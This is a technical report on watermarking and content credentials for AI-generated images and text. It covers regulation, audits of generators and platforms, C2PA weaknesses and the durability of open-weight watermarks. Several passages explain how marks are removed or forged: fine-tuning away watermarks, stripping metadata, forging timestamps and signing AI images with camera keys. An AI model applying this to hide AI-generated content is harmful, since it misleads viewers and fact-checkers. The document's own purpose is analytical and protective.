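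Image software had optional watermarks much earlier. The sample program that accompanied the first public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 added an invisible watermark to its pictures, but users could delete the watermarking code or load the weights into another program. In 2023, Hugging Face added Stable Diffusion XL, a newer model, to Diffusers, its library for running image generators. Diffusers soon made the watermark depend on a separate package, and marked pictures by default only if the user had installed it.

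Rijsbosch and colleagues generated pictures with five popular open-weight models through the web forms on the models' Hugging Face pages. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL, FLUX.1-dev and a modified version of FLUX. The forms ran on Hugging Face's servers, so users could not switch anything off. The researchers found no marks on any of the pictures, even though the developers of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, had both used an open-source watermarking library with some of their models.

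The same library did leave watermarks in pictures from six other systems, most of them mobile apps, whose providers had not disclosed any watermarking. Some app makers may have kept the default code. If so, a default can spread marking to companies that never planned it. But five of the six systems marked only some of their pictures.

Under the Code, providers normally have to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. Providers of free and open-source systems need only tell users in the documentation that they should leave the marks in place.

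### How many image generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each system, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and read each provider's documentation and any public code. They found machine-readable marking in 19 systems (38%), including five that marked only some pictures.

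| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with marking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 10 | 8 |
| App using another company's model, usually through a programming interface | 15 | 6 |
| Model or demonstration on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App under its own brand that did not name its model | 15 | 3 |

Marking was therefore common where one company controlled both the model and the service, and much rarer elsewhere. An app maker can watermark a finished picture whichever model produced it, so technical difficulty probably explains little of this difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that many of the large companies had their own reasons to mark. Several also run social networks or search engines, and may want to keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data.

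Few of the systems would have met the standard the Code later set. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata did not follow the C2PA standard for signed records. But the researchers may have missed some watermarks because they could test only for those with a public detector.

Visible labels were even rarer. Nine of the 50 systems put one on their pictures, and five of those nine let users avoid it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. Some small companies used the label partly to sell their paid version.

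These results date from 2025, before the EU duty applied, so they do not show that anyone broke the law. In June 2026, *AI Watermarking* still described marking as "limited but growing" and found it mostly on images, though it relied largely on what companies had announced. By August, about 190 organisations had signed the Code. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so a regulator could repeat the test on the same 50 systems.

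## What can content credentials prove, and do they survive sharing?

The Code of Practice asks for two marks on a picture. Signed metadata, such as a content credential, is usually the easier one to add to an old system because the software that saves the file can write it. A content credential can prove that a particular company signed a record about a file and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature protects, but not that the record is true. The credential also tends to disappear when people share the file, and in tests in 2025 and 2026 large social platforms often failed to label AI-generated content.

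### What a credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, sets out the format for content credentials in version 2.3 of its specification (C2PA, 2026). The basic unit is an assertion, a single statement about the file, such as that an AI system generated it or that someone cropped it. One assertion contains a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, which ties the record to one exact file.

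The software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. It also attaches a certificate in which an authority confirms who holds that key. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, commonly called a "content credential".

If someone later edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier one. A file can therefore carry its history, but a checker can compare only the newest hash with the current file.

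The signature normally belongs to the company that makes the software, not to the person using it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes a separate, optional statement that lets people attach their own identity.

### What a checker verifies

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe the checks in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. The checking program looks for a manifest in the file, tests the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

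If a picture from the 2025 image service passed all these checks, that would show that the service's operator signed a statement that AI made the picture, and that the picture has not changed since. Believing the statement still depends on trusting the operator, but viewers have little reason to doubt it, because a company rarely gains by falsely declaring its own output to be AI-generated.

A claim that a picture came from a camera is riskier to trust. Adam Horshack showed how to use a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. The signature was genuine, so a viewer could have wrongly taken it as evidence of a real photograph.

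Accurate credentials can also be used to make a real photograph look fake. Young and colleagues describe someone who puts a real news photograph into an AI editor and makes a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The editor accurately records that AI altered the picture. If a platform shows only the words "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible.

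A record can also be incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If an illustrator generates a face with Mage-Flow and pastes it into a photograph using software that doesn't support credentials, a later program may sign the result without recording that AI was used.

### Weaknesses in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several checking tools, and found problems even with the narrower claim that a checker will detect tampering.

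Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, after Horshack's demonstration. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature on the AI image as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly for privacy, since a query to the issuer can reveal which certificate someone is checking.

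Golaszewski and colleagues could also replace the timestamp on a signed image without the checkers detecting the change. They changed the GPS location on a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which was possible because the phone stores the location in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The specification allows such gaps so that people can remove sensitive details later.

Some credentials stop validating as they age. C2PA's specification supports trusted timestamps, which should let a checker confirm years later that a certificate was valid when the file was signed. But an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

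Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Young and colleagues are more optimistic about C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products and certificate issuers. Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine their source code.

These flaws matter less for marking AI output than for authenticating photographs. Someone who wants to hide that a picture is AI-generated can delete the whole record, which is easier than forging a timestamp. The expiry problem matters more, because a provider that marks a picture today may want people to be able to check it in five years.

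### Adding credentials to an old system

Like a watermark added after generation, a credential can be added without access to the model's internals, so it suits old models. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends adding a manifest at significant moments, such as when a program first creates or exports a file. The 2025 image service can update its export software to add the manifest.

A company can sign files that already exist. The image service, for example, could attach credentials to the pictures in its archive. The signature would show what the company states about those pictures when it signs them, so it would not be evidence from the time they were made.

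The company also needs a certificate that checkers will recognise. C2PA accepted new certificates on an interim trust list, but planned to freeze that list on 1 January 2026 and directed companies to its official list and conformance programme instead. For a small app maker, arranging this may take more effort than writing the code.

### Signing on a user's own computer

Suppose the small company from September 2026 also offers a desktop version of its app, which runs the model on customers' laptops. To sign pictures offline, the app needs a secret key on each laptop. The laptop's owner can usually replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes the credentials.

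Many computers have a security chip that stops people from copying a key. According to Young and colleagues, such chips do much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key without copying it. An owner could therefore get their computer to sign a false statement without seeing the key. They could also sign a real photograph as AI-generated, or turn signing off.

Phones are more secure than PCs because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's built-in restrictions, and can confirm to an outside service that the signing app is running unmodified. Developers would have to redesign most PC applications to get similar protection.

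The company could instead keep the key on its own server and have the desktop app send only the hash for signing. This would protect the key, but the server could not check whether the hash came from an AI-generated picture or a photograph. Signing also wouldn't work offline.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* normally requires providers to keep signing keys confidential and use certificates securely, but it lifts this requirement where the setting does not permit secure handling of the key, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The separate commitments to record in the metadata that AI made the content and to add a watermark still apply. The Code leaves unclear what kind of signature a provider should use when it cannot safely supply a key at all.

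An unprotected key could also weaken trust in other credentials. Young and colleagues worry that unreliable signatures from home computers will damage the reputation of those made on secure servers. Since version 2.3, certificates can reflect how secure the signing environment was. Platforms still have to decide how to explain that difference to viewers.

### How sharing breaks a credential

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials from files, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Platforms usually compress uploaded pictures to save space and bandwidth, and their software may write a new file without copying the manifest.

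Copying the manifest would not be enough. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that compression changes the data and therefore the hash, even if the picture looks the same. A checker would find the copied manifest but report that it no longer matches the file.

Platforms can avoid losing credentials on upload by signing a new manifest after compression and keeping the original manifest inside it. Viewers would then rely on both the platform's statement that it had only compressed the picture and the first signer's statement about where it came from. Young and colleagues encourage platforms to explore this approach. Credentials are thus lost on upload largely because of how platforms build their software.

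### Finding a lost credential again

A watermark can help recover a credential that a platform has removed. When the image service makes a picture, it can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put the copy's reference number in the watermark. If the picture later turns up without metadata, a detector reads the number and retrieves the manifest. C2PA calls a credential recoverable in this way "durable".

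A fingerprint stored next to the manifest can do the same job without changing the picture. But two different pictures can have matching fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. Storage can also become expensive, particularly for video, which may need fingerprints for individual frames and the soundtrack.

Recovering the record does not always restore the proof. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those, either the file still had a valid manifest whose hash matched or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

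If a platform has removed the metadata but left the picture data alone, a detector can still find the record for the original and match its hash to the picture. If the platform has also compressed the picture, the hash will not match. The detector can still find the record, but it cannot prove that the compressed copy shows the same thing as the original, because someone may also have changed a detail such as a face.

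Young and colleagues therefore advise against showing such results to the general public, though investigators could use them. That standard is strict for AI marking, because a viewer who only wants to know whether AI was involved can learn a lot from the watermark alone, provided that nobody has forged it. The recovered record adds details, such as which system made the original and when. If the signed history describes an ordinary photograph but the watermark points to an image generator, the conflict gives a fact-checker a specific reason to investigate.

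Recovery depends on somebody maintaining the repository. If the image service closes and its records disappear, the reference number in the watermark will no longer match any record. Someone who runs Mage-Flow at home has no such repository unless the software's maker provides one, and even then may not want to upload a record of every picture.

### What platforms did with marked content

The Washington Post tested an AI-generated video with content credentials on several platforms in 2025. None kept the credentials or let users see them, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, but its notice did not mention AI and was in the description, where viewers had to click to find it.

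Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) then examined why the results differed so much. IPTC maintains an older metadata standard that includes a tag for AI-generated pictures, but the tag is unsigned in ordinary photo metadata.

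| Platform | AI content labelled in Indicator's March test | IPTC's findings |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read C2PA records but not IPTC tags |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read both, but missed Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled all OpenAI content, missed Meta's tags |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed Meta's tags |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Appeared to read IPTC tags but not C2PA records |

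LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score for different reasons. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which used the IPTC tag. Pinterest recognised Meta's tag and OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, which followed a different version of the C2PA specification. Much of the failure therefore came from mismatched formats, which the companies could fix. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata.

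Indicator counted visible labels, so its results do not show how often platforms preserved the credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Both audits also predate the EU and California duties, which began in August 2026, and platforms may have improved since. But the March files came from three of the largest AI companies, and a picture without metadata from an old open-weight model would have given these platforms nothing to read.

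Membership of C2PA is a poor guide to whether a company adds content credentials. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Meta already had a seat in March, when Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding content credentials to pictures and videos from its own AI service.

### California's duty on platforms

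Starting on 1 January 2027, California requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Platforms must keep that data, or the digital signature, as far as technically feasible. They must also tell users when the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or other recording device captured it. Platforms must let users easily inspect the available data.

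A platform that discards credentials on upload, as those in the Post's test did, will then need to show that keeping them was not feasible. That will be hard to argue if the platform could sign a new manifest after compression. The duty also helps small providers. If the September app attaches a standard credential to a picture, a large platform will have to look for it, no matter how few users the app has or how old its model is.

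Young and colleagues warn that the rule could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. This conflicts with IPTC's advice to use its tag alongside C2PA. Whether platforms should display unsigned metadata may depend on what it is used to claim. An unsigned tag labelling a picture as AI-generated is still useful because most people have little reason to add one falsely, though someone might do so to discredit a real photograph. Much less trust is due to an unsigned tag labelling a picture as taken with a camera.

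The EU's Code is weaker on this point, as it only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata marks. It is firmer about AI tools that edit existing files. If a customer uploads a marked picture, the tool's provider has to keep the existing metadata marks as far as possible, apart from legitimate changes such as updating them to reflect the edit.

### Privacy

A record of how someone made a file can also help to identify that person. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights organisation WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses software with content credentials because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. Later she wants to anonymously send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. If the software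 has put her details in the file, sending it could expose her, even though she never used AI.

C2PA replies that credentials need not identify anyone. The signature normally comes from the software company, and the specification strongly encourages, but does not require, developers to let creators control whether certain information is recorded. The filmmaker's safety therefore depends on the software's default settings and on whether she understands them. Deleting the metadata may not protect her if a watermark still leads to a stored copy of it.

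WITNESS supports transparency rules for AI. To reduce this risk, its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* proposed separating data about tools from data about people. Information about which models and tools someone used, what they did and in what order would be mandatory. Information that could lead back to a person, an original source file or identifying circumstances would be protected by default. People could ask for personal information to be removed, and providers could remove it themselves if the record did not need it.

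WITNESS argued that the EU's general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. It also expected other countries to copy the Code, including some without comparable privacy laws.

The final Code adopts part of this. It encourages providers to add richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information. If personal data is strictly necessary, or a user asks to include it, providers must follow EU data protection law, and the Code encourages them to store the data separately from the AI mark. The Code contains no specific right to have personal information removed from a credential, so people have to rely on general data protection law.

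The Code does not require data about tools, although WITNESS wanted it to. Providers must record that AI generated or altered the content, but naming the system and the company is optional. California requires hidden disclosures to include details such as the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the date of creation. The 2025 image service would have to record all of these if it had enough users to fall under the California law. The small company could meet the Code's metadata commitment for its September app without naming itself or its model in the AI mark.

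## Can a watermark be built into open weights, and does it last?

A developer can train or edit an open-weight model so that its ordinary output carries a watermark. In tests, these watermarks usually survived when researchers compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware. They often faded when researchers fine-tuned the model or merged it with another, and people routinely do both with open weights. If a model is already public, the unmarked original is still available after the developer releases a watermarked version, and several of the best methods only work as intended if the developer keeps the original private.

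### Why the weights have to carry the watermark

People who run a model on their own computers can skip any watermarking step that runs outside the model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, therefore argue that a text watermark must be in the model's token probabilities, and so in the weights that produce them. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) lists this as the key requirement for open models. A user who wants unmarked text must then change the model, which takes more work than deleting a line of code.

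But people change open-weight models constantly, mostly for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues use "durability" to mean how well a watermark survives such changes. A hosted service doesn't have this problem because only the provider can edit the weights.

### Training a language model to imitate watermarked text

In the most common method, distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher that runs with a watermark, such as green lists, switched on. In the simpler version, the teacher writes a large amount of watermarked text and the student trains on it. In the other version, the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the token the teacher picked. Training then minimises

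loss = Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where qₜ stands for the teacher's watermarked probabilities at position t and pₜ for the student's. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The developer releases the student and can use the original detector, which counts green tokens.

The student usually learns the pattern imperfectly. Xue and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a weak green-list watermark, the teacher's text reached 0.99 and the student's only 0.84. Green lists that depend on the previous two tokens are harder for outsiders to work out, but also for the student to learn. With these lists, the student's text reached only 0.54, even though the watermark was stronger.

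OpenMark trains the watermarking rule together with the student model. A small network takes the previous ten words and scores every possible next token. The student learns to prefer high-scoring tokens, while the network shifts towards patterns that the student can learn. The developer checks a text by scoring its tokens with a private copy of the network and averaging the scores. OpenMark also estimates which changes to the weights would erase the watermark, and trains the student to be less sensitive to them.

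### Editing the weights directly

A developer can also add a watermark without retraining the language model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds a small random number to each bias in the model's last layer. A bias is a fixed amount that the model adds to a token's score in every context, so the change makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.

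The list of random numbers is the secret key. To check a text of about 300 tokens, the detector adds up the numbers for each distinct token. In unmarked text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out, while watermarked text tends to have a clearly positive total. Many popular open models have no biases in their last layer, so the developer would have to add them, and Xue and colleagues note that users could easily find and remove the addition.

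GaussMark, by Adam Block, Ayush Sekhari and Alexander Rakhlin, avoids this by adding random noise to existing model weights. Its detector calculates how the probability of a text would change if each of those weights moved slightly, then checks whether the pattern matches the secret noise. Detection requires running the model, so it takes more computation than counting tokens. *MarkTune* (2025) adds a round of fine-tuning to GaussMark and reports a better balance between text quality and detection, close to that of watermarks added during generation.

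OpenStamp, by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), edits the table of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The edit stores several green lists in that table, and the meaning of the text so far determines which of them has the most influence. The detector compares the marked model with the original:

score = (1/T) Σₜ log [p_marked(xₜ) / p_original(xₜ)]

Here T is the number of tokens, and the two probabilities are the ones the marked and original models assign to the token at position t. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because it contains more of the tokens whose probability the edit raised.

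The green-list test has a standard calculation for its false-alarm rate, but OpenStamp's score does not. Unmarked text from different sources can have different typical scores, so a threshold set on news articles might produce more false alarms on, say, student essays.

### Putting the watermark in an image model

Stable Diffusion and similar models first generate a compressed version of a picture, which a part called the decoder then turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria, 2023) showed that changing the decoder alone was enough to watermark every picture the model generates.

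The Stable Signature method starts by training one network to hide messages in pictures and another to read them. The developer keeps only the second, called the extractor, and chooses a fixed 48-bit signature. The developer then fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor can read that signature in the decoder's pictures, while keeping the pictures close to what the old decoder would have produced. The fine-tuning took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor (GPU).

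To check a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits and compares them with the signature. An unmarked picture would match about 24 bits by chance, and the probability of it matching 41 or more is about 3 in 10 million. At a stricter threshold, with a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, the extractor still detected 99% of unedited pictures from Meta's test model.

In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) built the watermark into either the decoder or the main network that generates the compressed picture. A user could avoid a watermarked decoder by swapping in another, but replacing the main network means replacing the model. To mark the main network, they first trained a separate program to watermark compressed pictures, then fine-tuned the network on pictures it had marked.

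When a separate program applied the paper's 64-bit watermark, before it was built into a model, about 95% of the bits could be read correctly, averaged over many kinds of editing. A comparable watermark added to finished pixels reached 98%. The paper reports that the model kept the separate program's robustness after training. However, the paper's main diffusion model generates pictures from a fixed set of categories, so these results may not carry over to a model like Mage-Flow that follows written prompts.

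Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with written prompts in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, and their watermark stayed readable after the model changes they tested. But they designed it for a hosted service, where the operator's server adds special words to each prompt to set the watermark. They considered changes the operator might make, for example to save computing power or add a new style. Someone with their own copy of the weights would also control the special words.

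### What happens when people modify the model

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether text watermarks survive fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, so the model needs less memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and merging combines the weights of two models.

They watermarked Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, in several ways and then modified it. For each version, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and set the detector to a 5% false positive rate:

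| Change to the marked model | Distilled green lists | Edited biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | Not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 75% | 67% | 69% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 24% | 48% |
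| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |

With only 100 texts per test, figures near 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points. But the drop after fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance. A detector that flagged texts at random would score 5% here, so 22% means that little of the watermark is left.

Quantisation and pruning do little damage to the watermark because both aim to keep the model's output the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary text does more damage because it teaches the model to use words at their ordinary frequencies again. Xue and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning a watermarked model on watermarked text instead, which left the watermark largely intact.

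LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, does less damage to the watermark. After 500 LoRA steps on web text, the detector still caught 76% of texts from the model with distilled green lists, and after 2,500 steps it caught 52%.

The maths row in the table probably makes the watermarks look more durable than they are in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned on maths but tested on news-like text, and they found that a watermark fades faster in the kind of text a model is fine-tuned on. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the newer Llama-3.1-8B at a 1% false positive rate. Fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in that kind of text, and to between 28% and 40% in other text. Someone who fine-tunes a model for German will mostly use it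 to write German, where the watermark is weakest.

### How much newer methods help

OpenMark lasts longer than earlier methods, but it still fades. Xue and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with maths fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning steps | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% |
| 300 | 70% | 43% |
| 1,500 | 37% | 17% |

After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the best earlier method tested had a detection rate of only 23% at a 5% false positive rate. OpenMark's 37% is higher, but still too low for most uses. If a publisher checked 10,000 submissions and 100 came from this fine-tuned model, the detector would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag about 495. When the marked model was merged equally with the unmarked original, OpenMark's detection rate was 57% at the same false positive rate.

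Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B. Quantising the model to 4 or 8 bits made no noticeable difference. They used LoRA to continue training on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. OpenStamp faded but remained easier to detect than GaussMark, edited biases or distilled green lists.

They then fine-tuned each marked model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. This is a common way to turn a basic language model into an assistant. At a 1% false positive rate, the results depended heavily on what the model was writing:

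| Watermark | News-like text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Edited biases | 97% | 71% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Distilled green lists | 95% | 9% |

The right-hand column matters more for an assistant. A developer who tested only on news-like text could conclude that distilled green lists had survived almost intact, even though the detector would miss 91% of the assistant's answers.

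More watermark training also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 63% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 47% with the usual amount of training. After fine-tuning on maths, it was 81%, compared with 48%.

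The maths figure rose to 91% when Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked GPT-2 from the start of its training. A model already in circulation would have to be retrained from scratch to do this. The researchers also warn that longer watermark training would be expensive for larger models, and that results on GPT-2 may not apply to them.

Scharff and colleagues designed the first text watermark made specifically to withstand merging. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. At each training step, they temporarily combine the student with the unmarked original:

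θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Here θ is the student's weights, θ₀ the original's, and α a random number between 0.1 and 1. Training then adjusts the student so that the combined model also produces watermarked text. With one popular merging technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with ordinary distillation.

With this method, merging fine-tuned models can recover some of what fine-tuning removes. Scharff and colleagues merged a version fine-tuned on German with one fine-tuned on maths, and the watermark was easier to detect in the result than in either version alone. This works because both versions descend from the same marked model. Training with the method took about six hours on eight GPUs, compared with four hours on four GPUs for ordinary distillation, so marking a model of this size takes a modest amount of computing power.

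### When someone wants the watermark gone

Most of these tests simulate changes made by people who aren't trying to remove the watermark. Someone who wants to erase it can choose whichever change damages it most. Fine-tuning on web text is an obvious choice, since it nearly erased every text watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. It also didn't make the writing worse, as measured by how predictable the text was to another language model.

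Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove their own Stable Signature watermark by fine-tuning the decoder, and found that flaws appeared in the pictures before the watermark was gone. A year later, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed it with a different kind of fine-tuning while preserving the pictures' quality. Developers' failure to break their own watermark mainly shows that one particular attack did not work.

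The same caution applies to one test of OpenStamp. Bakshi and colleagues wiped the edited layer and retrained it from scratch. Even after 800 million tokens, the model wrote very poorly, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) of 352, up from 15. But an attacker has no reason to wipe the layer. In their own LoRA test, fine-tuning from the marked weights weakened the watermark much more easily.

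Christ and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical guarantee. They prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove their watermark without ruining the model. The watermark is added by moving the model's biases a short distance in a secret direction. An attacker who doesn't know the direction has to guess, and with tens of thousands of biases, almost any guess is nearly at right angles to the right one. Removing the watermark by guessing therefore requires moving the biases so far that the text is spoiled.

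If the model has n biases, one for each token, the distance needed to add the watermark grows no faster than √n. The distance needed to remove it grows at least as fast as n/√(log n), which is larger by a factor of nearly √n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, but the true ratio also depends on constants that the proof doesn't specify.

Christ and colleagues tested attacks on a watermark in the language model OPT-6.7B. The strongest attack lowered the watermark's detection rate to 50% only after reducing the text's quality score to 0 out of 100.

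The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the biases and has no better guess at the original model than the marked one. Users can easily break the first assumption by fine-tuning all the weights. When Gloaguen and colleagues did this on web text, detection of the same watermark fell from 98% to 24% in 500 steps, with no loss of quality. The second assumption fails if the attacker has the original model. Detection from text also requires writing that is varied enough to carry the watermark.

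### Marking a model that is already public

The original weights of models like Mage-Flow and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are already public, but Christ et al., Xue et al., and Bakshi et al. all assume that the developer has kept the original weights private. Bakshi et al. say that OpenStamp does not apply to models whose original weights are already public. Anyone could subtract the old output layer from the new one to find the secret edit, or put the old layer back.

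A marked re-release can still be useful for people who don't mind the watermark. If a small company builds an app on the new version, the app's output carries the mark even if the company never thought about marking. With wrapper-level marking, the company has to install marking software and keep it running.

Image models have a practical advantage because Stable Signature changes only the decoder. Fernandez and colleagues say it works with most methods built on this type of model. If the illustrator from the first section had fine-tuned only the main network of such a model, the app maker could swap in a marked decoder without repeating the fine-tuning. But anyone could also swap the old decoder back in, since it is still online.

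Fine-tuned language models are harder to update. Their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the marked version, or merge that version with their existing model and accept a weaker watermark. Old copies and everything built on them stay unmarked until someone updates them.

How much output a re-release could reach depends on how many people upgrade and what they do next. If u is the share of the model's output that comes from upgraded copies, and f is the part of that share that comes from copies people have since fine-tuned, then

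detectable share = u × [(1 − f) × d₀ + f × d₁]

where d₀ and d₁ are the detection rates before and after fine-tuning. The table below uses OpenMark's rates at 1% false positives, 92% before fine-tuning and 17% after 1,500 steps. The upgrade and fine-tuning shares are invented for illustration:

| Output from upgraded copies | Detectable if nobody fine-tunes | Detectable if half comes from fine-tuned copies |
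|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 40% | 37% | 22% |
| 80% | 74% | 44% |
| 100% | 92% | 55% |

The share of users who upgrade may differ from the share of output they produce. Suppose 40% of users upgrade, but those who stay on the old version each generate twice as much. Upgraded copies then produce only 25% of the output, and the detectable share falls to 23% without fine-tuning and 14% with it. These figures also assume unedited texts of about 200 tokens. Paraphrasing and other attacks on finished content would lower them further.

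Someone generating fake reviews has a good reason to keep the old, unwatermarked copy instead of upgrading, so the watermark would be rarest in the output that people most want to detect.

Even honest users gain little from switching to a version whose only new feature is a watermark, and that version may be slightly worse. OpenMark lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on each of four standard tests. But in a test where Llama-3.1-8B solved tasks step by step as an agent, its accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked version.

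A developer would probably reach more people by putting the watermark in its next model, which people may want for other reasons. The developer could also keep that model's unmarked weights private from the start, as OpenMark and OpenStamp require.

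## How easily can marks be removed or forged?

Removing metadata takes no skill, because ordinary software can delete it and many platforms do so on upload. Watermarks are harder to remove. The best image watermarks survive almost everything people do when sharing a picture, but someone with a second image model and a good graphics card can erase many of them within seconds. Text watermarks become harder to detect as people rewrite the text. Forgers can also put an AI mark on a real photograph, which may harm trust more than removal does.

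### Screenshots, filters and compression

In 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms. People had shared screenshots of it, but a detector could still read Google's SynthID watermark and identify the picture as AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

Gowal and colleagues tested this kind of durability on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and overlaid logos, and set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found SynthID-O's watermark in 99.98% of the altered photographs. It found 99.7% when each change was at its harshest setting, and 98% under harsh combinations of changes. The best competing method reached 91% at ordinary settings and 83% at the harshest.

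Some older watermarks are much more fragile. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine watermarks on 100 pictures each. Eight of them hide a message, and for these the paper measured the share of the message's bits that a decoder could still read correctly. Guessing would get 50% right. Changing a picture's brightness or contrast cut the share from 100% to about 50% for a watermark in the same family as the one Stability AI has used. Someone could therefore erase such a mark by accident with a filter in a phone's photo app.

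### Redrawing a picture with another model

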